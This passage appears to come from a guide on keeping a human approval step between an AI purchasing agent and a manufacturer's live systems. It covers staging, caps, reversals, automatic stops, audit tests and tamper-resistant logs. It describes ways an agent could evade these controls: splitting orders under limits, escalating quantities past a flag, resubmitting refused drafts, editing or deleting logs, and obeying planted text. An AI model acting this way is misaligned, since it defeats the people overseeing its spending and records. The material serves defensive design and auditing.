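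The plant manager shouldn't be able to overrule the approver on an order he wants. The manufacturer can give that power to the finance controller instead, and record the controller's name and reason in the ledger each time. The manufacturer also shouldn't judge the approver by orders cleared per hour or by complaints from the plant, since she can improve both figures by approving everything.

A refusal also has to limit what the agent does next. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and, when the agent then tried another approach, couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the manufacturer's agent is told only that the order for 400 boxes failed, it may draft ten orders for 40 boxes, each looking exactly like the right one. The staging software should recognize new drafts for a part the approver has just refused, show her the earlier refusal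 and hold all the drafts until she decides.

The company can track the number of refusals, as long as it doesn't set a target. An approver who catches three-quarters of the wrong orders will refuse about 22 a month. A month with no refusals suggests that the agent has improved greatly or that nobody is reading the orders. The company can tell which by checking whether the approver caught the planted errors.

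Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals and rotating reviewers. The audit needs a high threshold here. Even a good approver would approve about 90 orders on average between refusals, so a run of 100 is not a sign of careless review. A run of 400 would happen only about 1% of the time if she were still catching three-quarters of the errors. Rotation brings in a fresh reviewer, but someone from another department may not know that the plant never needs 4,000 seals.

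### Approval as a ritual

Some critics would stop requiring approval for individual actions. The head of AI engineering at the networking company Extreme Networks warns in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become "a ritual without meaning" once systems prove reliable and alerts multiply. In this view, people should instead evaluate outcomes and check that the system stayed within its limits. The writer works for a vendor, but the evidence on fatigue and missed errors gives the warning some support.

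Reviewing outcomes can become a ritual too. In one of the article's own examples, an agent repairs a network overnight and makes three other changes. The person who reads the logs in the morning assumes all is well, because the logs record only part of what happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that they should supervise agents as they work. By the time anyone reviewed the outcome of the seal order, there would be 4,000 seals on the loading dock and an invoice for $40,000. Later review can replace prior approval for some cheap, returnable purchases, but not for this one.

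The critics are right that an approver who clicks through the whole queue stops none of the 30 wrong orders, and that her name in the ledger makes it look as though someone checked them. But an imperfect approver is still worth having. Even with the conventional prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. At that rate, the purchasing manager would stop 13 or 14 wrong orders a month with about nine hours of work.

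## Deciding which writes may commit without a person, and how to undo them

If each approver handles at most 50 orders a day, the manufacturer needs two approvers for the 95 orders its agent drafts. It could instead let the commit service place some orders under a fixed rule, without a person deciding on each one.

### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

Some researchers want a person to approve every write with serious consequences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require approval for payments, messages to outsiders, permission changes, deletions and software deployments, but would only log low-risk reads. It also acknowledges that the right number of approval prompts is unsettled. Too many lead people to approve mechanically, but with too few, a person may be asked only after the damage is done.

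Others want people to set limits, watch the results and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. New users of its coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they have moved from approving each action to monitoring. The engineer who wrote in TechRadar takes a similar view and would have agents only make suggestions at first.

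Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in finance may take considerable effort. A coding agent may also work for minutes at a time, so the user has time to interrupt it. The commit service places an order in a moment, and anyone who objects afterwards has to cancel it or return the goods.

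Reviewing afterwards can therefore replace approval only if the company can undo the write, the total loss is capped, and somebody notices the error while there is still time to undo it. Two $60 orders, both returnable within 30 days, can differ on the last condition. If the agent orders the wrong size of printer paper, the office finds out the same day. If it orders the wrong gasket for a machine that the plant services once a year, the box may sit unopened until long after the return period ends.

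The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants a person to approve every read or to leave every payment to software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and that the decisions left to them should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would relax approval only for agents that have proved reliable. Microsoft takes a similar approach with its Procurement Agent, which can't send follow-up emails to suppliers automatically until an administrator turns that feature on. Microsoft advises using the feature only after reviewing drafts "over a long period", but doesn't say how long or how few errors would be good enough.

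### Four questions about each write

For every kind of write, the manufacturer can ask whether the company can undo it, whether it leaves the company, how large it is, and whether later checks rely on the data it changes.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give a strict test for deciding which writes may commit without a person. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

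| Class | Suggested policy |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act alone |
| Restorable | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Never act alone |

They applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API appear irreversible. The figures are compatible, because agents may seldom call the irreversible tools they have. The share of irreversible actions could easily be higher for a purchasing agent, since every order it sends leaves the company.

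The labels also depend on who assigns them. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings an AI had suggested, and his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75. Much of the difference came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. The manufacturer should record the reason for each of its answers so that the next person can see what it assumed.

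| Write | Can the company undo it? | Does it leave the company? | How large is it? | Do later checks rely on it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note on an order | Yes, if the system keeps the old version | No | No money | Not if the screen labels it as the agent's | Fixed rule |
| Repeat order for paper | Usually, by returning the paper | Yes | $300 | Yes, the invoice match and later quantity checks | Fixed rule, within caps |
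| Change of bank details | The record, but not payments made since | No | No money that day | Yes, every later payment to the supplier | Person, after the phone call |
| Payment | Only if the recipient or a bank returns it | Yes | $9,600 | Yes, the check for invoices already paid | Person |

The bank-detail change shows why the fourth question is necessary, since the other three would let it through.

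Even a note can affect a later check. If the agent writes "plant confirmed 4,000 seals by phone" on an order, the purchasing manager may take it as evidence. The screen should show the agent's notes separately from facts people entered.

Small orders also affect later checks. The manufacturer flags any order over twice the previous maximum. If the largest past order for a bolt is 10 boxes, the agent can order 20 without a flag, then 40, then 80. The rule should count only past orders that a person approved.

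Payments are a poor place to start automating. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks without payment or budget errors, but the other nine each fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these failures. A fixed rule can catch both if it can compare each payment with the list price and earlier payments.

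### Letting small orders through

Suppose 1,200 of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly orders are repeat orders under $1,000, with an average value of $300. Committing them by rule would remove 60% of the reviews. These orders total $360,000, so only 4.5% of the $8 million the company spends would go unreviewed.

Skipping the reviews would also let through more mistakes. At the usual error rate of 1.5%, 18 of the 1,200 orders are wrong, and an approver who catches three quarters of them would stop 13.5. Skipping the reviews saves 40 hours, worth $1,800, so it pays only if the average wrong order costs less than $133. If half of the wrong orders are a total loss at $300 each, the average is at least $150, and the company would do better to keep the reviews.

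The result changes if the automatic checks run first and send any flagged order to a person. Suppose the checks flag 80% of wrong orders and 5% of correct ones, regardless of order size.

| | Every small order commits | Flagged orders go to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Orders committed by rule | 1,200 | About 1,126 |
| Additional wrong orders a month | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| Value of the time saved | $1,800 | $1,690 |
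| Cost per wrong order at which the rule stops paying | $133 | $626 |

With the checks in place, the rule saves money even if the company loses the full average order value on each additional wrong order. It also leaves the purchasing manager with about 42 orders a day, which she can handle alone. The calculation omits orders where a mistake does more harm than the price would suggest, such as a $40 fuse order where receiving the wrong fuse stops the production line.

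The commit service must calculate the order's value itself. Otherwise, a $4,000 seal order that the agent mispriced at $400 would qualify for the rule. The service should multiply the quantity by the contract price in the ERP system, and send the order to a person if there is no contract price.

### Splitting and caps

The figure of 4.5% holds only while the agent behaves normally. A limit on the value of each order doesn't limit the number of orders. If the agent malfunctioned and kept placing $990 orders for paper, it could spend about $197,000 in a day before the automatic stop at 200 drafts.

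The same gap lets a large purchase through in pieces. Suppose the plant needs 600 filters at $16 each, or $9,600 in total. The purchasing manager should see that order, but if it is split into twelve orders of 50 filters, each order costs $800 and qualifies for the rule.

The Palm Beach County Office of Inspector General's *Splitting Purchases* (2025) defines a split purchase as one intentionally divided to stay within purchase limits. An employee might do this to hide a bribe or to avoid paperwork. An agent might do it because someone told it to keep the plant supplied without delays, and small orders go out faster. It might also split a purchase without considering the limit, for example by drafting a separate order for each machine that needs filters.

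A cumulative cap catches the split regardless of the reason for it. For example, the manufacturer could let the rule commit at most $2,000 to any one supplier in any 30-day period.

| Order for 50 filters | Total with this supplier | $1,000 limit per order | With the $2,000 cap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $800 | Commits | Commits |
| 2nd | $1,600 | Commits | Commits |
| 3rd | $2,400 | Commits | Goes to a person |
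| 12th | $9,600 | Commits | Goes to a person |

The first two orders still go out, so the cap reduces unreviewed spending from $9,600 to $1,600. The purchasing manager then sees the other ten together, with the total.

*SoK* (2026), a review of payments between software agents on blockchains, describes the same weakness in rules that check one transaction at a time. Payments that are each valid can together exceed the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing. Whether the cap prevents this depends on how it is defined.

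If the total resets on the first of the month, the agent could spend $2,000 on the 31st and another $2,000 the next day. A rolling total avoids this. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' spending, keeps rolling totals for the day, week and month, and includes amounts reserved but not yet spent. If it left those out, two orders arriving at the same moment could each be approved as under the cap but together exceed it.

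The total also has to include orders to related suppliers. O'Reilly's *Fraud Audit Program* defines structured purchasing as several orders to "the same or related vendor" that are each below a threshold but together exceed it. The manufacturer can group suppliers that share a bank account, address or owner. A second cap, applied per part, would catch filters bought in small lots from twelve unrelated suppliers.

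If the small orders are spread over 300 suppliers, each supplier averages $1,200 a month, so a $2,000 cap would not affect most of them. The few with more business can have higher caps, but someone other than the agent's owner should set them. To find split orders that stay below every cap, the anti-corruption center IACRC recommends listing purchases by date, amount and supplier, then looking for related purchases just under a threshold.

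### What happened when software skipped reviews

Bindschaedler and colleagues used their records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened if software had skipped some reviews. For code changes, the software reused earlier decisions on identical changes and let through changes to documentation files if other automatic checks passed. It would have skipped 8.5% of the 33,056 reviews. Its decision would have differed from the reviewer's in about 0.1% of all cases, or about 1% of the skipped reviews, which were the only ones where it could differ.

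A rule for translations did much worse. It skipped review of short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on structure and glossary terms. The rule raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and the overall rate at which the software disagreed with the human record by 5.20 points, so the two disagreed on about 63% of the passages the rule exempted from review.

Those 63% of passages were not necessarily wrong, because the record shows only whether the translator approved or edited a passage. Replacing a correct phrase with a smoother one therefore counts as disagreement. A keyword search found a reason for only 13.8% of the disagreements among all the skipped translation reviews, and most of those were edits that smoothed or reordered the text. The 63% figure is still a good reason not to use the rule, since people evidently wanted to change most of what it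 would have published.

Low disagreement can also mislead, because the human record contains mistakes. Suppose the manufacturer took a rule that approves every order and compared it with the purchasing manager's past decisions. She refuses 22 or 23 of the 2,000 orders, so the rule would disagree with her only about 1.1% of the time, which is as good as the result for code. But it would also approve all 30 wrong orders. When almost every order is correct, the company has to check how the rule handles the wrong ones.

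Before a rule lets a write skip review, Bindschaedler and colleagues require the policy to state which cases the rule covers, what the automatic checks verify, which failures they don't check for, and how to reverse a bad result. The manufacturer's rule might cover repeat orders under $1,000 from existing suppliers, with checks on price, quantity and duplicates, but not on whether the plant still uses the part. If the supplier doesn't accept returns, the company can't state how to reverse a bad order, so the order should go to a person.

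### Reversing and compensating

The company corrects a wrong accounting entry with a reversal. Suppose accounts payable approves the $40,000 invoice for seals in March and finds the mistake in April. A reversal dated April cancels the $40,000, a new entry records what the company owes, and an auditor can follow all three entries. Deleting the invoice would leave the March reports showing a debt that no record explains. It would also require someone to have permission to delete invoices, which could be used to hide fraud. With reversals, neither the agent nor the commit service needs permission to delete a posted entry.

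Outside the accounts, the company needs compensating actions, which counteract an earlier step without erasing it. *POLAR* (2026) traces their use with AI agents to the saga, a database method that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. *POLAR* describes a recent version in which the software prepares a compensating action for each step of a long task and, if the task fails, runs those actions in reverse order. For the seals, the company would ask for a refund if it had already paid, get a credit note for the invoice, record the return of 360 boxes and reduce the order to 40.

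Compensating actions correct the records, but they may still cost the company money. A 15% restocking fee on $36,000 of seals would be $5,400, and someone would also have to pay for the truck. Each compensating action is also a new write, often with an external effect, and canceling the wrong order could stop the production line. The commit service should therefore apply the same four questions to these actions.

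Restoring an old copy of a record can erase other people's work. Suppose the agent raises the reorder level for bearings from 200 to 2,000 on Monday, and on Tuesday a planner corrects the supplier's delivery time in the same record. Restoring Monday morning's version would undo both changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. Software that restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the later work, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A merge removed the mistake and kept the later change, as long as they were in different paragraphs.

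The commit service can prepare for this by saving each field's old value before it writes. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of PwC similarly recommends having a fixed script create an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. To undo the change to the reorder level, the service would set the level back to 200 only if it was still 2,000.

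The screen for undoing a task should show which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design that previews which steps the software would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. If the manufacturer's screen offered only a button labeled "undo order", a clerk might press it after the goods had shipped and assume nothing more was needed.

### Delaying the release

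Stopping an order before it leaves is cheaper. Orders committed by rule can wait in the outbox for a while, and anyone may cancel them during that time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a notification and a brief window, such as 30 seconds, for actions of medium risk. That might be enough for someone watching the agent work, but the purchasing manager would have to be at her screen 54 times a day.

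The manufacturer could instead send all the automatic orders at 4 p.m., after she has had an hour to look through the list. She might notice four orders for filters from the same supplier, even though she wouldn't study each order. Some parts would arrive a day later. If she is away and nobody looks, the orders go out anyway, so the delay can't replace approval for anything the company couldn't undo.

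### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects against deletion and corruption, as long as the agent can't delete it too. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume that its agent deleted. Snowflake offers write-once copies that it says no user, role or agent can alter or delete, not even the account's administrator. A company with a different supplier can get much of the same protection by keeping copies in a separate account whose login isn't stored on the agent's machine or the commit service's.

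Backups are much less useful for correcting a single bad order, because restoring last night's copy would also erase the rest of the day's records. Suppliers would still have the day's orders and would deliver goods that the system had no record of. It is better to open the backup separately and copy back only the damaged records.

Few agent systems can trace and undo the consequences of a bad decision. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of external effects such as payments was even rarer. Cordon can roll back a failed task in milliseconds, but only because the changes have not yet left its private copy.

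### An automatic stop

The manufacturer needs a way to stop a run of bad orders when nobody is watching. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) limits how much each agent can spend and how many changes it can make in a period. Its circuit breaker hands the work to a person after repeated failures or refusals. According to the paper, runaway loops are the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

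The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires such stops at European securities firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must block unusually large orders and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must also count each order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

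An alert is no substitute for an enforced limit. Before the market opened on the day of Knight Capital's losses, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, and nobody acted on them, according to the SEC. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts. It also had a firm-wide capital limit, but had not linked it to the account that received the trades.

At the manufacturer, small orders total about $17,000 on an ordinary day, so the commit service could stop committing orders by rule once the day's total reaches $25,000. It would also hold any orders still in the outbox and send new drafts to the purchasing manager, so urgent parts could still be ordered. The finance controller would turn the rule back on after finding the cause. This limit would interrupt the occasional busy day, but it would stop the loop of $990 paper orders after 25 of them.

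### What the company cannot take back

A settled bank transfer is the clearest case. *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how the center tries to help fraud victims by asking the recipient's bank to freeze the account. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that in 2025 the center handled 3,900 such incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%.

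Those are only the cases that reached the center, and the frozen money was not necessarily returned. IC3 put the year's losses from business email compromise, the type of fraud that includes false requests to change a supplier's bank account, at $3 billion. The process is also meant for fraud, so if the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the company has to ask for the money back or accept the next delivery in place of a refund.

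Disclosed information can't be taken back either. If the agent emails one bearing supplier's prices to another, it can ask the recipient to delete them, but the recipient will still know them.

Goods fall in between. The supplier may take back standard seals for a fee, but it is unlikely to take back seals cut to the plant's own drawing because it has no other customer for them. The manufacturer should send orders for made-to-measure parts to a person even when they cost less than $1,000.

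## Testing the separation and keeping evidence

Suppose the manufacturer's internal auditor knows of no order that reached a supplier without approval. The separation may be working, but perhaps nobody has tried to send such an order, or one went out unnoticed. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a control directly, because finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that the control works.

### Six attempts that should fail

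The auditor tries to get orders into production without a proper approval. He uses a dummy supplier whose email address belongs to the company, so that a successful attempt does no harm.

| Attempt | How he makes it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Commit with the agent's own identity | Uses each login and token the agent can reach to create an order in production | The ERP system refuses the write |
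| Approve one's own draft | Approves a draft from the agent's login, then from the login of the person who started the task | The commit service rejects both approvals |
| Alter a draft after approval | Changes the quantity in one approved draft and the delivery date in another | The hashes don't match, and the commit service blocks both |
| Reuse an old approval | Attaches to a repeat order an approval from someone who has since left purchasing | The commit service asks for a new approval |
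| Commit while the approval service is down | Switches off the ledger and sends the commit service a draft | The draft waits |
| Reach production from staging | Tries the production database, supplier portal, import folder and mail server from the agent's machine | The connection fails, or the change waits for approval |

The log should also record each refusal, with its time, login and reason. If the ERP system refuses an order but doesn't record the refusal, the company may never learn that its agent keeps trying to place orders every night.

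An attempt can also fail for a reason unrelated to the protection being tested, such as a mistyped password or a crashed commit service. The auditor should therefore first send a properly approved order through the commit service and check that it succeeds, then change only what he is testing. He has to test overlapping protections separately. If a network rule blocks the agent's machine, an attempt from there doesn't test the agent's permissions, so he should repeat it from a machine that the rule lets through.

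The tester should attempt forbidden actions himself, using the agent's credentials. If he instead asks the agent to place a forbidden order and it declines, he learns only that it declined that time.

The fifth attempt is worth making even though it means switching off a working system, because it can reveal a fault that would otherwise stay hidden until the ledger failed. For example, a programmer who didn't want a stuck ledger to hold up the plant may have set the commit service to go ahead after waiting 30 seconds. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) says that companies should run tests that take a system offline during planned outages where possible. For the manufacturer, that could be a Saturday morning.

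The sixth attempt takes a day because changes made in the portal reach the ERP system overnight. The auditor enters a new bank account for the dummy supplier, and the next morning it should be in the supplier clerk's queue, not in the supplier record.

The person who built the commit service knows it best but shouldn't run the tests. Under AS 2201, an external auditor may not rely on work by people with little objectivity, however competent they are. The builder can explain the system to the auditor, who then chooses and runs the tests. These tests cover only the routes that somebody has listed. To look for others, the company can hire an independent penetration tester, who should ideally study the system before trying to break in.

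NIST also wants organizations to recheck the affected controls after each system change. At the manufacturer, an ERP upgrade or a new role for the agent could restore a permission that IT staff had removed. A script can repeat the first four attempts every night, with the other two repeated only after major changes.

### Testing the design and testing months of operation

Six refusals on one Saturday are good evidence about the design but weak evidence about how the company has approved orders since January, so the auditor needs a different test for each.

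To check the design, he can also do what auditors call a walkthrough. He follows one order from the agent's draft to the accounts, using the same screens and documents as the staff, and asks people at each step what they do when something goes wrong. If he asks how the plant orders an urgent part after the purchasing manager has gone home, someone may mention that the manager's password is on a note in the drawer, which none of the six attempts would have revealed.

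Because the commit service compares hashes the same way every time, one test covers months of operation, provided the auditor can show that nobody changed the program or its settings in that time. The purchasing manager may read orders carefully in March and hardly at all in December, so the auditor has to look at her decisions across the year.

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking, watching the work, inspecting the records, and performing the control again. Asking is never enough by itself. The purchasing manager, for example, will probably say that she reads every order, and she will read more carefully with an auditor beside her. The ledger shows that she approved an order after 40 seconds, but not what she looked at. To perform the control again, a colleague can take the saved evidence snapshots for some past orders, without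 her decisions, and decide each order himself. Any wrong order that he refuses but she approved deserves a closer look.

AS 2201 doesn't set how many months a test of operation must cover, though a longer period gives more evidence. The manufacturer's test should cover at least a busy month and a holiday, when a substitute approves the orders. If the manufacturer replaces the commit service in November, it will have little evidence by the end of December that the new one works. Under the standard, auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that nobody can predict them.

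Showing that a control is failing generally takes less evidence than showing that it works. A single order that reached a supplier without approval can prove that the commit service can be bypassed, but a sample with no such orders can't rule out a bypass.

### What a sample of 60 can show

Suppose the auditor randomly picks 60 of the roughly 2,000 orders committed in a month and finds a valid approval for each. If a share p of the orders lacked one, the chance that all 60 sampled orders had one would be (1 − p)^60. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the sample rules out only failure rates above about 4.9%, so nearly 100 orders could have been committed without valid approval that month.

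A larger sample narrows the range slowly. If every sampled order has an approval, the limit is 11.3% for 25 orders, 4.9% for 60 and 1% for 300. If one of the 60 orders has no approval, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

Samples are especially likely to miss rare failures. If one order bypassed approval that month, a sample of 60 would miss it 97% of the time, and it could be the $40,000 order for seals.

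The auditor should also draw the sample from the orders in the ERP system and look for the approval of each. If he instead picks 60 approvals from the ledger and checks that each led to a correct order, he will never find an order that has no approval.

### Checking every order

A program can make the same comparison for all 2,000 orders. For each one, it looks up the ledger entry by draft number and checks that the approver didn't draft, edit or ask for the order. It computes the hash of the order in the ERP system and compares it with the approved hash. It also checks that the approver had the authority at the time and approved the order before the commit. It checks orders committed under a fixed rule against the version of the rule in force that day.

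The first run will probably find mismatches, many of them harmless. Suppose the program checks 1,980 orders and reports the following.

| Mismatch | Orders | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| No approval in the ledger | 5 | A buyer typed in four during an outage, and one came from the planning software already Approved |
| Approver also edited the order | 1 | She raised a quantity, and nobody reviewed the change |
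| Hash differs | 7 | The suppliers agreed to new delivery dates after the commit |
| Approval is later than the commit | 2 | The staging server's clock was two minutes fast |

Nine of the 15 orders were flagged because of faults in the comparison, which the company can fix by saving a copy of each order at commit and synchronizing the clocks. The other six went out without the approval they needed, four of them because a person still had unchecked write access. A random sample of 60 orders would have missed all six about 83% of the time.

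The full check has no sampling error for the month it covers, but it shows only that the records agree. If the purchasing manager lends a buyer her password, his orders will match her approvals. An intruder who can write to both the ERP system and the ledger can also make their records match. The check also requires records that the company may not have, such as hashes for orders placed before it installed the commit service. A company that rents its ERP system may not be able to export every field.

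Sampling is still the practical way to test anything that needs a person's judgment, such as whether an approved order was right. The manufacturer can run the full check every night and have the colleague make a fresh decision on 60 past orders every quarter.

Acciarri and Sullivan likewise recommend moving from periodic tests to continuous monitoring. They argue that periodic tests suit controls that behave the same way each time, while an agent can act differently when its inputs change. That is a good reason to monitor the agent, though the commit service should behave the same way whatever the agent does.

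### What the log must hold

Acciarri and Sullivan suggest a simple test of a company's records. An auditor picks a random transaction that an agent carried out and asks the company to reconstruct it from the first step to the final entry in the accounts. For the 500 bearings, the manufacturer would need to answer these questions.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who or what started the order? | The person who asked, or the reorder rule and whoever last changed it |
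| What produced the draft? | The agent's login, its software and model versions, and copies of the quotation and stock figures it used |
| What did the approver know? | The evidence snapshot, the flags and the version of the screen |
| What did she decide? | Her own login, the decision, the time, any edit and any reason for refusing |
| Which rules applied? | The policy version and her authority that day |
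| What did the company do? | The order's hash, the ERP order number, the email to the supplier and any later reversal |
| What did the software stop? | Every refused attempt, and every override with the name of whoever made it |

All these records should carry the transaction's shared identifier, so that nobody has to match them by time and amount.

The approver also must not be able to credibly deny her decision. NIST SP 800-53 calls this non-repudiation and gives approving a procurement request as an example. If three people share a "purchasing" login, no one can tell from the log which of them approved the bearings.

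The auditor should reconstruct the order from the stored records, because running the agent again may produce a different draft. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe four ways to replay a decision, ranging from displaying the stored record to repeating every step against the live systems, but they tested only displaying the record. They point out that the ledger shows what a reviewer saw and decided, but not what she would have decided if the screen had presented the evidence differently.

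### Keeping the agent out of the log

An agent that can write to the log can add an approval that nobody gave or delete the record of a refused order, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. An agent asked to free up disk space may delete old log files, and one that has read planted text may add whatever entries the text specifies. The staging software, the commit service and the ERP system should therefore write the entries. The agent's explanations can go in as quoted text, labeled as the agent's.

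The same rule applies to people. SP 800-53 says that whoever administers access permissions shouldn't also administer the audit records, and warns that privileged users who are subject to an audit may interfere with the records. The protections NIST lists include write-once media, a separate system for the log, and approval by two people for any deletion. A good start for the manufacturer would be to keep the log in a separate account that the ERP administrator can read but not change.

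A missing entry is harder to find than a wrong one. The manufacturer can look for gaps in four ways.

- The log numbers its entries in order, and a program reports any missing number. Some databases also skip a number when a write fails, so a gap isn't proof of tampering.
- Each entry includes the hash of the one before, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain or cut off its end. To detect this, the software sends the latest hash to the finance controller every evening.
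- A program compares the log with records that the log's administrator can't change, such as the mail server's list of sent orders and the bank statement.
- The nightly script makes its four forbidden attempts. If the four refusals aren't in the log by morning, logging has failed.

The fourth method matters because a refused order leaves no trace at the supplier or the bank, so there may be no outside record to compare it with.

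The company also has to decide what happens when the log stops working. NIST offers a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another log can take over. The manufacturer could choose the reduced mode, in which the agent keeps drafting but the commit service places no orders until the log works again.

### What the standards require

SP 800-53 has three controls close to this subject. AC-5 requires an organization to identify the duties that need separating and set access permissions to match. CM-3 requires it to review, approve and record changes to a system, and an optional addition blocks each change until it is approved. CM-5 restricts who can make such changes, and its optional additions limit privileges in production and require approval from two people.

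CM-3 and CM-5 cover changes to hardware, software, settings and procedures, although their wording could also describe the approval step. They would apply if someone edited the commit service or raised the spending limit for small orders. An order for 400 boxes of seals is an ordinary business record, so AC-5 applies instead. AC-5 lets each organization decide which duties to separate, so a company could satisfy the wording with a list that omits purchasing.

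NIST groups its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an unofficial copy, lists AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines and CM-5 in all three.

None of these three controls mentions AI agents. AC-5 refers to the duties of "individuals", and an agent isn't one, although NIST's explanation also refers to roles. AC-6, the control on least privilege, covers "processes acting on behalf of users". An agent fits that description, so the manufacturer can apply the catalog to it without waiting for a new edition.

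AS 2201 describes how auditors should test the controls that matter to the accounts, but it doesn't prescribe an approval step for purchases. The auditor uses the same control framework as the company's managers, usually the one published by COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies. The current edition was published in 2013, long before companies gave AI agents access to their orders.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lists segregation of duties as control 5.3 in its annex and the separation of development, test and production environments as control 8.31. OSA's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* matches NIST's AC-5 to control 5.3 and to another on access rights, so a company can probably use much of the same evidence for the NIST and ISO controls. Control 8.31 is meant to keep unfinished software away from live data, so a company could meet it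 fully while its agent places unapproved orders in production.

Guidance written for agents is still at an early stage. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance adapted from the baselines. Two of the proposed overlays would cover single agents and groups of agents. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both as proposals when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026, and offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. The update also renamed the project because an executive order of September 29 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A search for the old title may therefore miss newer documents.

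OWASP, a software security nonprofit, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models. OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions.

| Text | Whom it binds | Does it mention AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and contractors whose contracts require it | Not in the three controls above |
| AS 2201 | Auditors of companies listed in the US | No |
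| ISO/IEC 27001 | Companies that seek certification or promise it to customers | No |
| NIST's planned agent overlays | Nobody yet | Yes |
| OWASP's list, and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody | Yes |

If the manufacturer is privately owned and has made no such promises, none of these texts requires it to separate anything. A customer, lender or insurer may still ask for evidence, and the manufacturer could answer most of their questions with the results of the six attempts and the nightly check.

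### Measures to watch between tests

The finance controller can follow four figures each month. The first is the number of commits without a matching approval, which should be zero. Anything higher calls for an investigation the same day. But the figure will also be zero if the nightly check has stopped running or reads last month's data. To test the check, the controller can have someone enter a $1 order for the dummy supplier directly into the ERP system and see whether it appears in the next report.

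The refusal rate varies by chance. With an average of 22 or 23 refusals a month, anything from about 13 to 32 is ordinary, so a fall from 25 to 17 means little. The rate can also rise without more errors, for example when the agent resubmits a refused draft three times and the approver refuses it each time. Counting refused orders instead of refused drafts avoids this.

Time per approval is easy to measure, but the average can hide rushed approvals. If the purchasing manager spends ten minutes on each of five flagged orders and five seconds on each of the other 90, her average is 36 seconds, about the same as that of the volunteers who used the clearest approval screens. The share of orders approved in under ten seconds would show how many she approved quickly. That measure is imperfect too, because ten seconds may be enough to review a routine order for a box of paper, and a screen left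 open during an hour's lunch is recorded as an hour of review.

The number of reversals includes only mistakes that somebody found and corrected. If the plant keeps all 4,000 seals because returning them is too much trouble, the company has wasted $36,000 but the number doesn't change. The number may also rise because a new storekeeper checks deliveries properly, which is an improvement. A wrong order from March may not be reversed until June, so the controller should count each reversal against the month of the original order and treat the latest months as incomplete.
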